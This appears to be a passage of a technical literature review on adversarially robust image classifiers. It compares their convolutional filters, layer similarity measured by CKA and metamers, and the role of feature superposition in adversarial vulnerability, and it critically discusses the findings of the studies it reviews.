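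### How the filters differ

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the weights of robust and standard networks directly in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*. They took 71 robust networks with 13 different architectures from RobustBench, and a standard network for each architecture. The comparison covered the 3 by 3 filters of weights that most convolutional networks use, about 616 million of them in the robust networks.

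They discarded filters with weights near zero and scaled each of the others so that its largest weight was 1 or −1. Any such filter is a weighted sum of nine basic patterns, which they found with principal component analysis. For each basic pattern i, they compared how often each coefficient x occurs in robust filters, P_i(x), and in standard ones, Q_i(x):

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_x \left[P_i(x)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)} + Q_i(x)\log\frac{Q_i(x)}{P_i(x)}\right]$$

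The weight w_i is the share of the variation among filters that pattern i explains. The result is zero if robust and standard filters have the same distribution of shapes, and grows as the distributions differ more.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference was large in the first convolution, small through most of the network, and largest in the last fifth. On ImageNet, it peaked somewhat earlier, 70–80% of the way through the network. That comparison leaves out the first convolution because ImageNet networks use larger filters there.

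The difference near the input may help block attacks. Almost all the robust networks had many first-layer filters that add up the colour values of a single pixel and ignore its neighbours. A ReLU after such a filter acts as a threshold, so a small perturbation has no effect where the sum stays below zero. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations of some of these filters for a clean and an attacked picture, and the perturbation had disappeared from parts of the picture, such as the cat or the background. They show this on an example and don't measure how much of the networks' robustness the thresholding accounts for.

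In the deepest layers, standard filters looked much alike, mostly like small blurs, while robust filters varied more. This difference does not necessarily mean that the deepest layers matter most for robustness. Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset the late layers of standard VGG networks without harming performance, so those layers may learn little that the network needs for its decisions. Adversarial training might simply make the network use these layers, in which case the filters would differ greatly even if the change contributed little to robustness.

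The measure can also miss changes that matter. It scales every filter to the same maximum, so doubling all the weights in a layer would leave the result unchanged, even though the layer would then double any disturbance passing through it. For whole networks, the difference between robust and standard filters was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 on ImageNet. Yet the robust ImageNet networks classified 30.8% of attacked pictures correctly on average, so a network can become considerably more robust while the overall mix of its filter shapes barely changes.

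Gavrikov and Keuper note that standard ImageNet networks have varied filters but aren't robust, and conclude that varied filters alone don't make a network robust. They describe the filters of robust networks as less redundant, whereas Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have more redundant channels. Both can be right, because Carletti and colleagues compared activations, and two quite different filters can produce nearly the same activations if their inputs are alike.

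### What happens to early layers during ordinary training

These comparisons all use fully trained networks. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues compared a network's activations on clean and corrupted pictures at several points during ordinary training. They used CKA, a score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same pictures. In the early layers, the similarity was highest near the start of training and then declined. The deeper layers showed no such steady decline.

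They tested corruptions such as noise, blur and changes of contrast, but not adversarial attacks. The distinction matters because a network that is robust to one is not always robust to the other, as Chen and colleagues showed.

To test whether the change in the early layers affects the decision, Yang and colleagues stopped training those layers after a few epochs and let the rest continue. For a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. They also tried training the early layers for longer, resetting them to their earlier weights and continuing with a much lower learning rate, which gave 43.1%. The gains varied a lot between architectures, and accuracy on clean images often fell slightly.

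The paper's title says that robustness emerges early in training, but one of the paper's tests suggests a simpler explanation. The early layers of a ResNet-18 were frozen at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Every freezing point beat ordinary training, and freezing earlier was, if anything, slightly better. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so training can't have produced whatever robustness they have. It seems more likely that ordinary training makes early layers more sensitive to corruptions, and that limiting it avoids some of the damage.

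This agrees with what Siddiqui and Breuel found when they reset early layers and attacked the network, although their gain may have been partly trivial. A small gain on blurred or noisy pictures falls far short of robustness against PGD. An early layer that ignores random noise may still respond strongly to a perturbation that an attacker fitted to its weights.

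## What whole layers represent and how similar they are

Retraining a layer tests what it can do but doesn't show what information it normally passes on. To study that without working out what each unit represents, researchers can search for different pictures that produce nearly the same activations, which shows what differences the layer ignores. They can also score how similarly two layers arrange the same set of pictures. Robust and standard networks differ by both methods. The evidence is more mixed on whether robust networks resemble one another.

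### Pictures that a layer treats as the same

Ilyas and colleagues made pictures of this kind as training data when they rebuilt CIFAR-10 to match a network's penultimate layer. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich used the same procedure to compare networks. They always started from a picture of a different class than the target, and they call the result an inverted image.

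With standard versions of VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet, the inverted images looked almost exactly like the starting picture. With robust versions (ℓ2 budget 3), the inverted images contained visible parts of the target. When the target was a fish in front of a dark background, the fish's fins and texture appeared but the background did not. Klabunde and colleagues infer that both robust networks relied mainly on the fish. This single example doesn't outweigh the tests in which robust networks depended more on backgrounds.

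Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had described the same contrast in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They could reconstruct an image that resembled the original from a robust network's activations, but a standard network's activations did not constrain the image enough for this to work.

Vision scientists call such pictures metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a person or a model processes as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise, matched the activations of one layer at a time and asked people what the resulting pictures showed. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but often not those made from the late layers of standard networks. Adversarial training made late-layer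 metamers easier to recognise, though people still did worse on them than on ordinary pictures.

The metamers show that faint patterns can completely replace a fish's fins in producing a standard network's late-layer activations, and that this is much harder in a robust network. They don't show that a standard network's late layers ignore everything a person sees, because the search stops as soon as the activations match. In an ordinary photograph of a fish, the fins may still produce most of the response.

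### Reading one network's metamers with another

If two networks ignore the same differences between pictures, metamers made for one should also be metamers for the other. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests this in the penultimate layers of ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The experimenters trained each architecture both normally and adversarially, from two random starting points.

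The ResNets shared many invariances when they all had the same kind of training, and fewer when one was standard and the other robust. Most internal comparisons don't include networks with the same kind of training as a baseline. At least for ResNets, a standard and a robust network differ more than two standard networks with different starting weights or depths do.

Adversarial training also made networks of different architectures share more invariances. A second test compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. Their early layers shared the most invariances, and adversarial training raised the score in every layer.

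### How CKA compares two layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses ordinary pictures and needs no search. Show the same n pictures to two layers and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per picture and one column per unit. Shift each column so that its average is zero. The linear version of the score, which Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, use throughout, is

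$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, CKA finds which pictures get similar activations in each layer and measures how closely the two patterns of similarity match. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the pictures are a brown cat, a brown truck, a white cat and a white truck. An object unit gives 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and a colour unit gives 1 for brown and −1 for white. Layers built from these units have the following scores:

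| First layer | Second layer | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Object unit | Colour unit | 0 |
| Object unit | Both units | 0.71 |
| Object unit | Both units, colour three times as strong | 0.11 |
| Colour unit | Both units, colour three times as strong | 0.99 |

In the last two rows, the second layer still separates cats from trucks perfectly, because one of its units responds only to that difference. Yet CKA rates it as almost identical to a layer that contains no information about the object. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most between pictures, which may not be what the decision depends on. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge a similar earlier finding, that deleting components closely tied to accuracy from a layer can leave its CKA score almost unchanged.

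CKA also stays the same if one reorders the units, multiplies all activations by a constant, or rotates or reflects the whole arrangement. This is useful for comparing networks whose units have no common order, but even a score of 1 doesn't show which unit in one network corresponds to which in the other. Klabunde and colleagues also note from earlier work that a few pictures can dominate the score, and that in early layers it can depend heavily on which pictures one chooses.

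### Distant layers in a robust network

Cianfarani and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of layers in standard and robust networks. On CIFAR-10 they used WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, with an ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two subsets of ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. The standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.9% accuracy on clean images. The robust one had 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 44.2% under attack.

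In the standard networks, the layers formed blocks, and each layer arranged the pictures similarly only to other layers in its block. In the robust networks, even layers far apart had high similarity scores, and the blocks were much fainter. Cianfarani and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the blocks all but disappear, and in the conference version that they fade significantly. The blocks grew fainter as the training budget increased. Two other measures of similarity showed the same trend in a ResNet-18.

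Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. They suggest that a harder task leaves the network with less spare capacity, since narrowing a network also made its layers more alike. But making a robust network about ten times as wide barely changed the pattern, which is hard to explain if lack of capacity is the main cause.

The example with cats and trucks suggests another explanation, that a robust network may carry a strong, coarse signal such as overall colour through all its layers. Distant layers would then have high CKA scores even if the later ones add important distinctions between classes. This would fit the extra colour units in robust networks and the channels that are active on every picture. Removing the few directions in which the activations vary most and recalculating CKA could test this explanation.

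Cianfarani and colleagues compared standard and robust networks with the same architecture and data, the comparison most relevant to the main question, and found very low similarity between them on clean images. The networks therefore differ even without an attack, and the difference extends beyond their final layers.

This casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that early layers play similar roles in standard and robust networks. Cianfarani and colleagues infer this because the first two groups of layers came close to their final state within about ten epochs in both kinds of training, but layers can settle equally quickly on different solutions.

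### Small changes to a single picture

Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural frames*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the layers of a robust network. They make 19 small natural changes to one picture, such as a slight rotation or a shift in hue, and record the direction in which a layer's activations move for each change. These 19 directions are the layer's neural frame, and CKA can compare the frames of two layers just as it compares two tables of activations.

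By this measure, the layers of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 5 differed more from one another than those of a standard ResNet-50. Training on heavily distorted images had a similar but weaker effect.

Both findings can be true because they concern different scales. The changes moved a picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 10 on average, while the nearest other picture in ImageNet is about 82 away. Ordinary CKA mostly reflects the large differences between pictures. Suppose an early layer places four pictures at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and rotating each picture slightly moves it by 1. If a later layer rounds these values to the nearest ten, CKA between the two layers over the four pictures is exactly 1, but the later layer no longer responds to the rotation.

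A robust network might keep the broad arrangement of pictures while its layers respond differently to small changes. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different pictures, budgets and mostly different architectures. Some independent evidence suggests that the scale of the comparison matters. Earlier work with ordinary CKA found larger differences between layers in ResNets than in vision transformers, but Kvinge and colleagues, using frames, found larger differences in the transformer.

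They also measured how many independent directions of change survive in a layer. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the frame and the others are σ₂, σ₃ and so on, the stable rank is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A layer's stable rank equals k if the layer responds equally to k independent changes, and is close to 1 if one response dominates. With stronger adversarial training, the stable rank in early layers fell slightly for natural changes and rose for random noise. Kvinge and colleagues say that robust networks tend to preserve noise in early layers, which seems to conflict with the evidence that perturbing the picture changes their units' activations less.

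There is no conflict, because the stable rank doesn't depend on the size of the response. If a standard layer multiplies one noise direction by 10 and 18 others by 1, its stable rank is 1.18. If a robust layer multiplies all 19 by 0.5, its stable rank is 19, even though it responds less to each. A high stable rank for noise may simply mean that the robust layer lacks the kind of greatly amplified direction that an attacker would look for.

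### Clean and attacked pictures

Cianfarani and colleagues also used CKA to compare a layer's activations on clean pictures with its activations on the attacked versions. In standard networks, the score stayed high in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network for Imagenette and Imagewoof, but fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In robust networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers, where it dropped.

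This agrees with the growth of the sensitivity ratio in VGG-16. It gives weaker support to the claim by Cianfarani and colleagues that the early layers of standard networks are themselves robust, because in the retraining experiments, ordinary training of the first layers was enough to ruin a robust network. Something harmful therefore passes through those layers. If pictures typically differ by 10 in an early layer and the attack moves each by 0.5, CKA will barely change, but later layers can amplify the 0.5.

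CKA can be high even when an attack makes a classifier fail on every picture. In the layer with both units and the stronger colour signal, an attack could reverse the sign of the object unit on every picture. Every cat would then have the activations of a truck of the same colour, so a classifier trained on clean pictures would get all of them wrong. CKA between the clean and attacked activations would still be exactly 1, because the attack only reflects their arrangement. Real attacks are unlikely to produce a perfect reflection, but CKA is also insensitive to partial ones. The sensitivity ratio would detect the change because it compares each unit with itself.

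The same study tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Examples made on a standard WRN-28-10 reduced the accuracy of two narrower standard networks to 15% and 4%. Examples made on a robust WRN-28-10 left standard networks with 73% to 79% accuracy. On these examples, the activations of the robust source and the standard target already differed just after the first layer.

In experiments by Springer and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial examples made against slightly robust networks transferred especially well to standard networks. The degree of robustness probably explains the difference. A strongly robust network relies on coarser patterns, so an attack just strong enough to change its decision may leave a standard network with plenty of other evidence for the correct class.

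### Whether robust networks become alike

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) proposed that robustness restricts networks so strongly that all robust networks for a task learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or starting weights. As Klabunde and colleagues recount it, the evidence was that robust convolutional networks on ImageNet were highly similar by CKA and used similar features of the input, while standard ones weren't and didn't. If this held generally, studying one robust network in detail would explain a great deal about all the others.

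The work on neural frames is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Kvinge and colleagues say their measure shows that architectures become more similar as robustness increases, but the comparison they describe uses only ResNet-50s. They compare a network trained with a budget of 5 to networks trained with budgets of 0.1 and 3, and then to itself. The networks with budgets of 3 and 5 were trained more similarly than those with budgets of 0.1 and 5, so we would expect them to be more alike even if robustness did not itself increase similarity.

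Klabunde and colleagues tested the proposal more widely, using networks with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks with the same budget and training data.

Besides CKA, they used three measures of similarity for the penultimate layer. One finds the rotation that best aligns two sets of activations, and another compares their topology. The third compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. If eight of the ten are the same, the two lists contain twelve different pictures between them, so the score for that picture is 8/12, or 0.67.

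They made every comparison on ordinary pictures and again on inverted images from one of the two networks. These are the trends as the training budget grows:

| What they compared | Ordinary pictures | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | Less agreement | More agreement |
| Penultimate layers, ImageNet | More alike | More alike |
| Penultimate layers, 100-class subset and CIFAR-10 | No significant trend, except in nearest neighbours | More alike |

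The right-hand column is good evidence that robust networks come to rely on more similar patterns. An inverted image keeps the patterns one network uses and omits much of what usually accompanies them, so a second network can respond correctly only if it can use the same patterns. The scores still show clear differences between the networks, so the networks had not converged on one solution.

The falling agreement on ordinary pictures is harder to interpret because clean accuracy also falls as the budget grows, so some of the lost agreement could come from more unrelated mistakes. Two networks that are each right on 95% of pictures must agree on at least 90% of them, while two that are each right on 60% may agree on as few as 20%. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed that agreement was far below the maximum that the differences in accuracy allow, but two networks of moderate accuracy would not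 be expected to reach that maximum.

Differences in the penultimate layer don't seem to explain the disagreements. Klabunde and colleagues separated the ImageNet pictures on which two robust networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. The networks' activations were slightly more similar on the pictures where they disagreed, according to CKA and two of the other measures. They were less similar on those pictures according to the neighbour measure, but typically by less than one neighbour in ten.

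They then replaced the final layer of each robust network with a new one and trained it for 30 epochs on clean ImageNet pictures. The new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust networks did, and also more than the original standard networks did, except in pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet-18. Agreement rose even though the new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the originals, which should have lowered it.

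The original final layers seem to cause much of the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the layers below become similar only late in training, when the final layers have too little time left to adjust. But giving every network's final layers the same short, simple training might increase agreement on its own, so the final layers of standard networks would need the same retraining before the higher agreement could be attributed to robust representations.

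### Forty-five robust networks for handwritten digits

Even networks that appear equally robust could differ inside. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Three networks were trained normally, and the other 45 covered every combination of three kinds of one-step adversarial training, five perturbation budgets and three random starting points.

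For each network, they compared the second hidden layer's representations of clean and attacked digits. They reduced the layer's 64 dimensions to three, using a method that tries to keep nearby points together. They then divided the average distance between a clean digit and its attacked version by the typical distance between two clean digits. They also counted how often the clean version was among the ten clean digits nearest to the attacked one.

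Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack used in its training. The networks given what they call ℓ∞ training lost the least accuracy, but attacks moved their activations furthest. At the highest attack budget, the average displacement was 0.233, and the ten clean digits nearest to an attacked digit included its original only 30% of the time. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

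Much of this reversal comes from the attacks. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by ε. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call ℓ∞ instead adds

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

which changes only the most influential pixel by ε and all the others by less. If three pixels have gradients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the first attack changes all three by 0.1, and the second changes them by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. At the same stated budget, a standard network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under the first and only 5.5 under the second. The networks with ℓ∞ training therefore trained against a weak attack and then took an easy test.

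When all the networks face the same attack, the disagreement over the ranking disappears. These are the results for the fast gradient sign method at the highest budget:

| Training | Accuracy lost under attack (points) | Displacement of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Compared with standard training, training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the displacement of activations by 28%. A defence can therefore make activations considerably more stable while preventing few errors, presumably because many attacked digits still end up just past the decision boundary. But the study gives little reason to think that equally robust networks organise digits in very different ways. Ismalej and colleagues also tested only small networks against one-step attacks, and have yet to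 extend the analysis to convolutional networks or transformers.

### One internal solution or several

Cianfarani and colleagues compared WRN-28 networks of ten different widths. The robust networks were very similar to one another in their early layers but varied much more in the last group of layers. The standard networks showed the opposite pattern. Adversarial training may therefore constrain how a network first processes an image much more than how it later separates the classes.

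CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had similar layers, and so did networks trained with PGD and with TRADES. With larger attack budgets, the deeper layers diverged, even between networks trained against related attacks.

Cianfarani and colleagues were surprised that networks trained against simulated snow resembled those trained against Gabor noise, a wavy pattern that looks nothing like snow. A simple explanation is that neither network differed much from a standard one. The Gabor network classified 93.1% of clean pictures correctly and the snow network 90.2%, compared with 94.9% for the standard network and roughly 86% for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks.

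Robust networks therefore don't seem to share a single internal solution. Networks trained against similar attacks share early processing and rely on similar patterns, but their later layers vary with width, budget and data, and their final layers often give different labels.

Even a perfect match between two layers wouldn't establish that the same features drive the decision. When Klabunde and colleagues retrained the final layers of networks, each new layer received the same activations as the old one, so any similarity measure gives the highest possible score. The new layers were nevertheless less accurate and less robust, so they must have weighted those activations differently.

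## How many features a network packs into a layer

Similarity scores compare how two layers arrange pictures, but they do not measure how many features each layer represents. In this literature, a feature is anything a layer represents along one direction, whether or not it predicts the label. A layer with 512 units can represent more than 512 features if the features share units, but this causes some confusion between them. Researchers call this superposition, and several have proposed that attackers exploit the confusion. If so, adversarial training might make a network robust by reducing the number of features it represents. Under a rival theory, adversarial training leaves the features almost the same and removes only a small, harmful part of them.

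### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features, fur, wheels and leaves. It can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for leaves. The layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value in the picture. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction v_j and adds up the products. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading as

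$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

Here a_j is the true value of feature j, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Each pair of directions in the example has an overlap of −0.5, so the fur reading is the fur value minus half the sum of the wheels and leaves values.

If a picture contains only wheels, with a value of 1, the three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which gives exactly the right result. If the picture contains both wheels and leaves, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few occur in the same picture.

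Suppose a picture has a fur value of 0.3 and wheel and leaf values of 0.1 each. Its fur reading is 0.2. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can raise fur to 0.4 and remove the other two, which doubles the reading to 0.4. Half of that increase comes from removing the wheels and leaves, which have nothing to do with fur. If each feature had its own unit, the same attack would only raise the reading from 0.3 to 0.4.

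The effect grows with the number of features. If a layer represents n features as unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker who can change the features by an ℓ2 length of ε can move the reading of one feature by up to ε√(n/m). That is 1.22ε for three features in two dimensions and 2.24ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) say superposition requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. A unit that responds to several patterns doesn't establish superposition, because rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees can make each of two units respond to both features without any interference between them. In the tightest arrangement, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A ReLU can read both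 if they rarely occur together, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks in which they could measure superposition directly. Each network gets a list x of 100 feature values, compresses it into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct the list:

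$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The columns of W are the feature directions. The constants b can be negative, which lets the ReLU also remove small positive interference. A well-represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of all squared weights in W by the 20 dimensions gives roughly the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the sparsity of the inputs. When all features were always present, there was no superposition. With sparser inputs, the networks packed in more features, and attacks with a size of 10% of the average input length did more damage, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks trained on sparser inputs look less vulnerable.

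They then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, feature directions overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Attacks on the non-robust network activated many interfering features at once, while attacked inputs in the robust network activated about as few features as clean ones.

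But both measures depend on the length of the directions as well as their number and angles. If every direction became 30% shorter, every overlap would fall by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), even with the same features at the same angles. Gorton and Lewis found that robust and non-robust networks arranged their features in very similar ways, so shorter directions could account for part of the difference, and we would have to count the features to find out whether adversarial training removes any.

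### Whether attacks follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks on standard networks use interference. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network passes this information through m dimensions, usually fewer than k. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct answer after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same.

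Let W_e be the weights that lead into the m dimensions, and let w_j and w_k be the directions along which the network reads classes j and k. For a given ℓ2 budget, the perturbation that most favours k over j satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_k − w_j. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is limited evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not there is superposition.

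Removing the superposition is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack size tested. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy. When one class direction was forced to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

Interference may also help explain why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

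The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of a vision transformer and used the overlaps between class directions to predict an attack's side effects on the other classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. They calculated these correlations from successful attacks, so attacks evidently work on image classifiers even when the class directions hardly interfere. The effect doesn't always require a narrow layer. In a transformer without one, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective dimensions of the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

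They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave to future work how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

### A dataset with known robust features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied this question using the same kind of toy model, again with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the standard one. Elimadi chose this range because the difference is consistent there. Both networks drop most features when inputs are less sparse and keep them all when inputs are very sparse.

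This settles the question of length for these networks, because some features do disappear. To find out which ones, Elimadi built a dataset in which each feature's robustness is fixed in advance:

1. Draw 100 random values between 0 and 1 and set those below the sparsity level to zero.
2. Choose 30 features at random as the robust ones and multiply their values by 6.0.
3. Multiply the other 70, the non-robust ones, by 0.2.
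4. Train one network on clean inputs and another on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs.
5. Compare the list of dropped features with the list of non-robust ones.

The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The standard network dropped no features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

The relative sizes of the features and the attack help explain this result. At a sparsity of 0.9, an active robust feature has a value of about 5.7 and an active non-robust one about 0.19. The attack's length is a tenth of the average input's, or about 0.9. It can change a non-robust feature by almost five times its value, which is more than enough to erase or fake it, but can change a robust one by only about a sixth of its value. Reading the non-robust features is then nearly useless and can still interfere with the others. The network still uses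 superposition, however. If the 30 remaining directions have length 1, there are 1.5 features per dimension, as in the example with fur, wheels and leaves.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features were those with the most harmful interference. This claim is doubtful because the calculation first rescales the features' directions to full length. A dropped feature's direction has almost zero length, so it hardly interferes with anything. After rescaling, the calculation measures the angle of this tiny remainder, which may have little to do with why training removed the feature.

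### How far the synthetic result carries

The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing non-robust features. Elimadi defined which features were robust and which were non-robust before training, so the results couldn't influence the definition. The standard network kept all 100 features in two of the four settings, so lack of room alone can't explain why the robust network dropped 70.

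A feature can count as kept even if the network barely represents it. The network recovers a feature's value multiplied by the squared length of its direction, so a feature with a direction of length 0.1 counts as kept even though only 1% of its value is recovered. The standard network may have kept some of the weak features this faintly.

The exact match is also partly due to the dataset, in which every robust feature is 30 times as large as every non-robust one. In the earlier calculation with two normal distributions, where features could be any size, robust training reduced the weight of a fragile feature gradually instead of removing it. A dataset with a continuous range of sizes would probably give a less exact match. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two sizes.

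A more basic difference from photographs is that the synthetic data has no classes to predict. The toy network has to reconstruct everything, so a feature's size determines both how robust it is and how much it matters to the loss. In photographs, non-robust features matter because they predict the label. Some of them also seem to be entangled with robust features, as Springer and colleagues suggest, whereas the two groups are independent in the synthetic data.

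The retraining experiments of Bakiskan and colleagues don't fit complete removal of non-robust features either, because fragile patterns seemed to pass through the first robust convolutions. Robust image classifiers may drop non-robust features in later layers, or they may keep them but stop relying on them.

### Estimating superposition in a trained classifier

Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. If x is the list of activations, x' the reconstruction and z_i the strength of dictionary feature i, a common version minimises

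$$\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Another version, TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero.

Gorton and Lewis trained TopK autoencoders on four stages of ImageNet classifiers with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When they allowed the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. They infer that robust networks have less superposition, because a layer with fewer features in use should be easier to describe with a few of them. (They describe the classifiers as ResNet-18s, but the channel numbers they give, from 256 to 2,048, belong to a ResNet-50.)

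The redundant channels that Carletti and colleagues found in robust networks could be another explanation, though Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of one. If 512 channels consist of 256 pairs of near copies, the autoencoder has only 256 different numbers to reconstruct, so its error falls even if those numbers encode as many features per dimension as before. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations, which removes differences in size but not redundancy.

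They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. In earlier stages, PGD raised it by 10% to 40%. One would expect this if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder may need more features to represent any unfamiliar activations, and attacked pictures produce activations in standard networks that clean pictures rarely do. Testing the autoencoder on other unfamiliar pictures would help separate the two explanations.

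### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They add up how strongly an autoencoder's dictionary features respond over many inputs and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total. The effective number of features F and the amount of superposition ψ in a layer with N units are

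$$F = e^{H(p)},\quad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i \qquad\qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, but only about 2.6 when one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. Rare and weak features therefore add little to F. In 100 toy networks with 20 features and five hidden units, F had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

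Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks with different amounts of adversarial training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The direction of the change depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. This table combines their results with those of the other studies:

| Network and task | How the study measured it | Features after adversarial training |
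|---|---|---|
| Toy model, 100 features in 20 dimensions | Length of the directions (Gorton and Lewis; Elimadi) | Fewer |
| ImageNet classifier, 1,000 classes | Autoencoder error (Gorton and Lewis) | Probably fewer |
| Small networks, two classes | Effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Effective features | Up to 60% fewer, mostly in early layers |
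| One hidden layer with 8 units, MNIST | Effective features | Fewer, however many classes |
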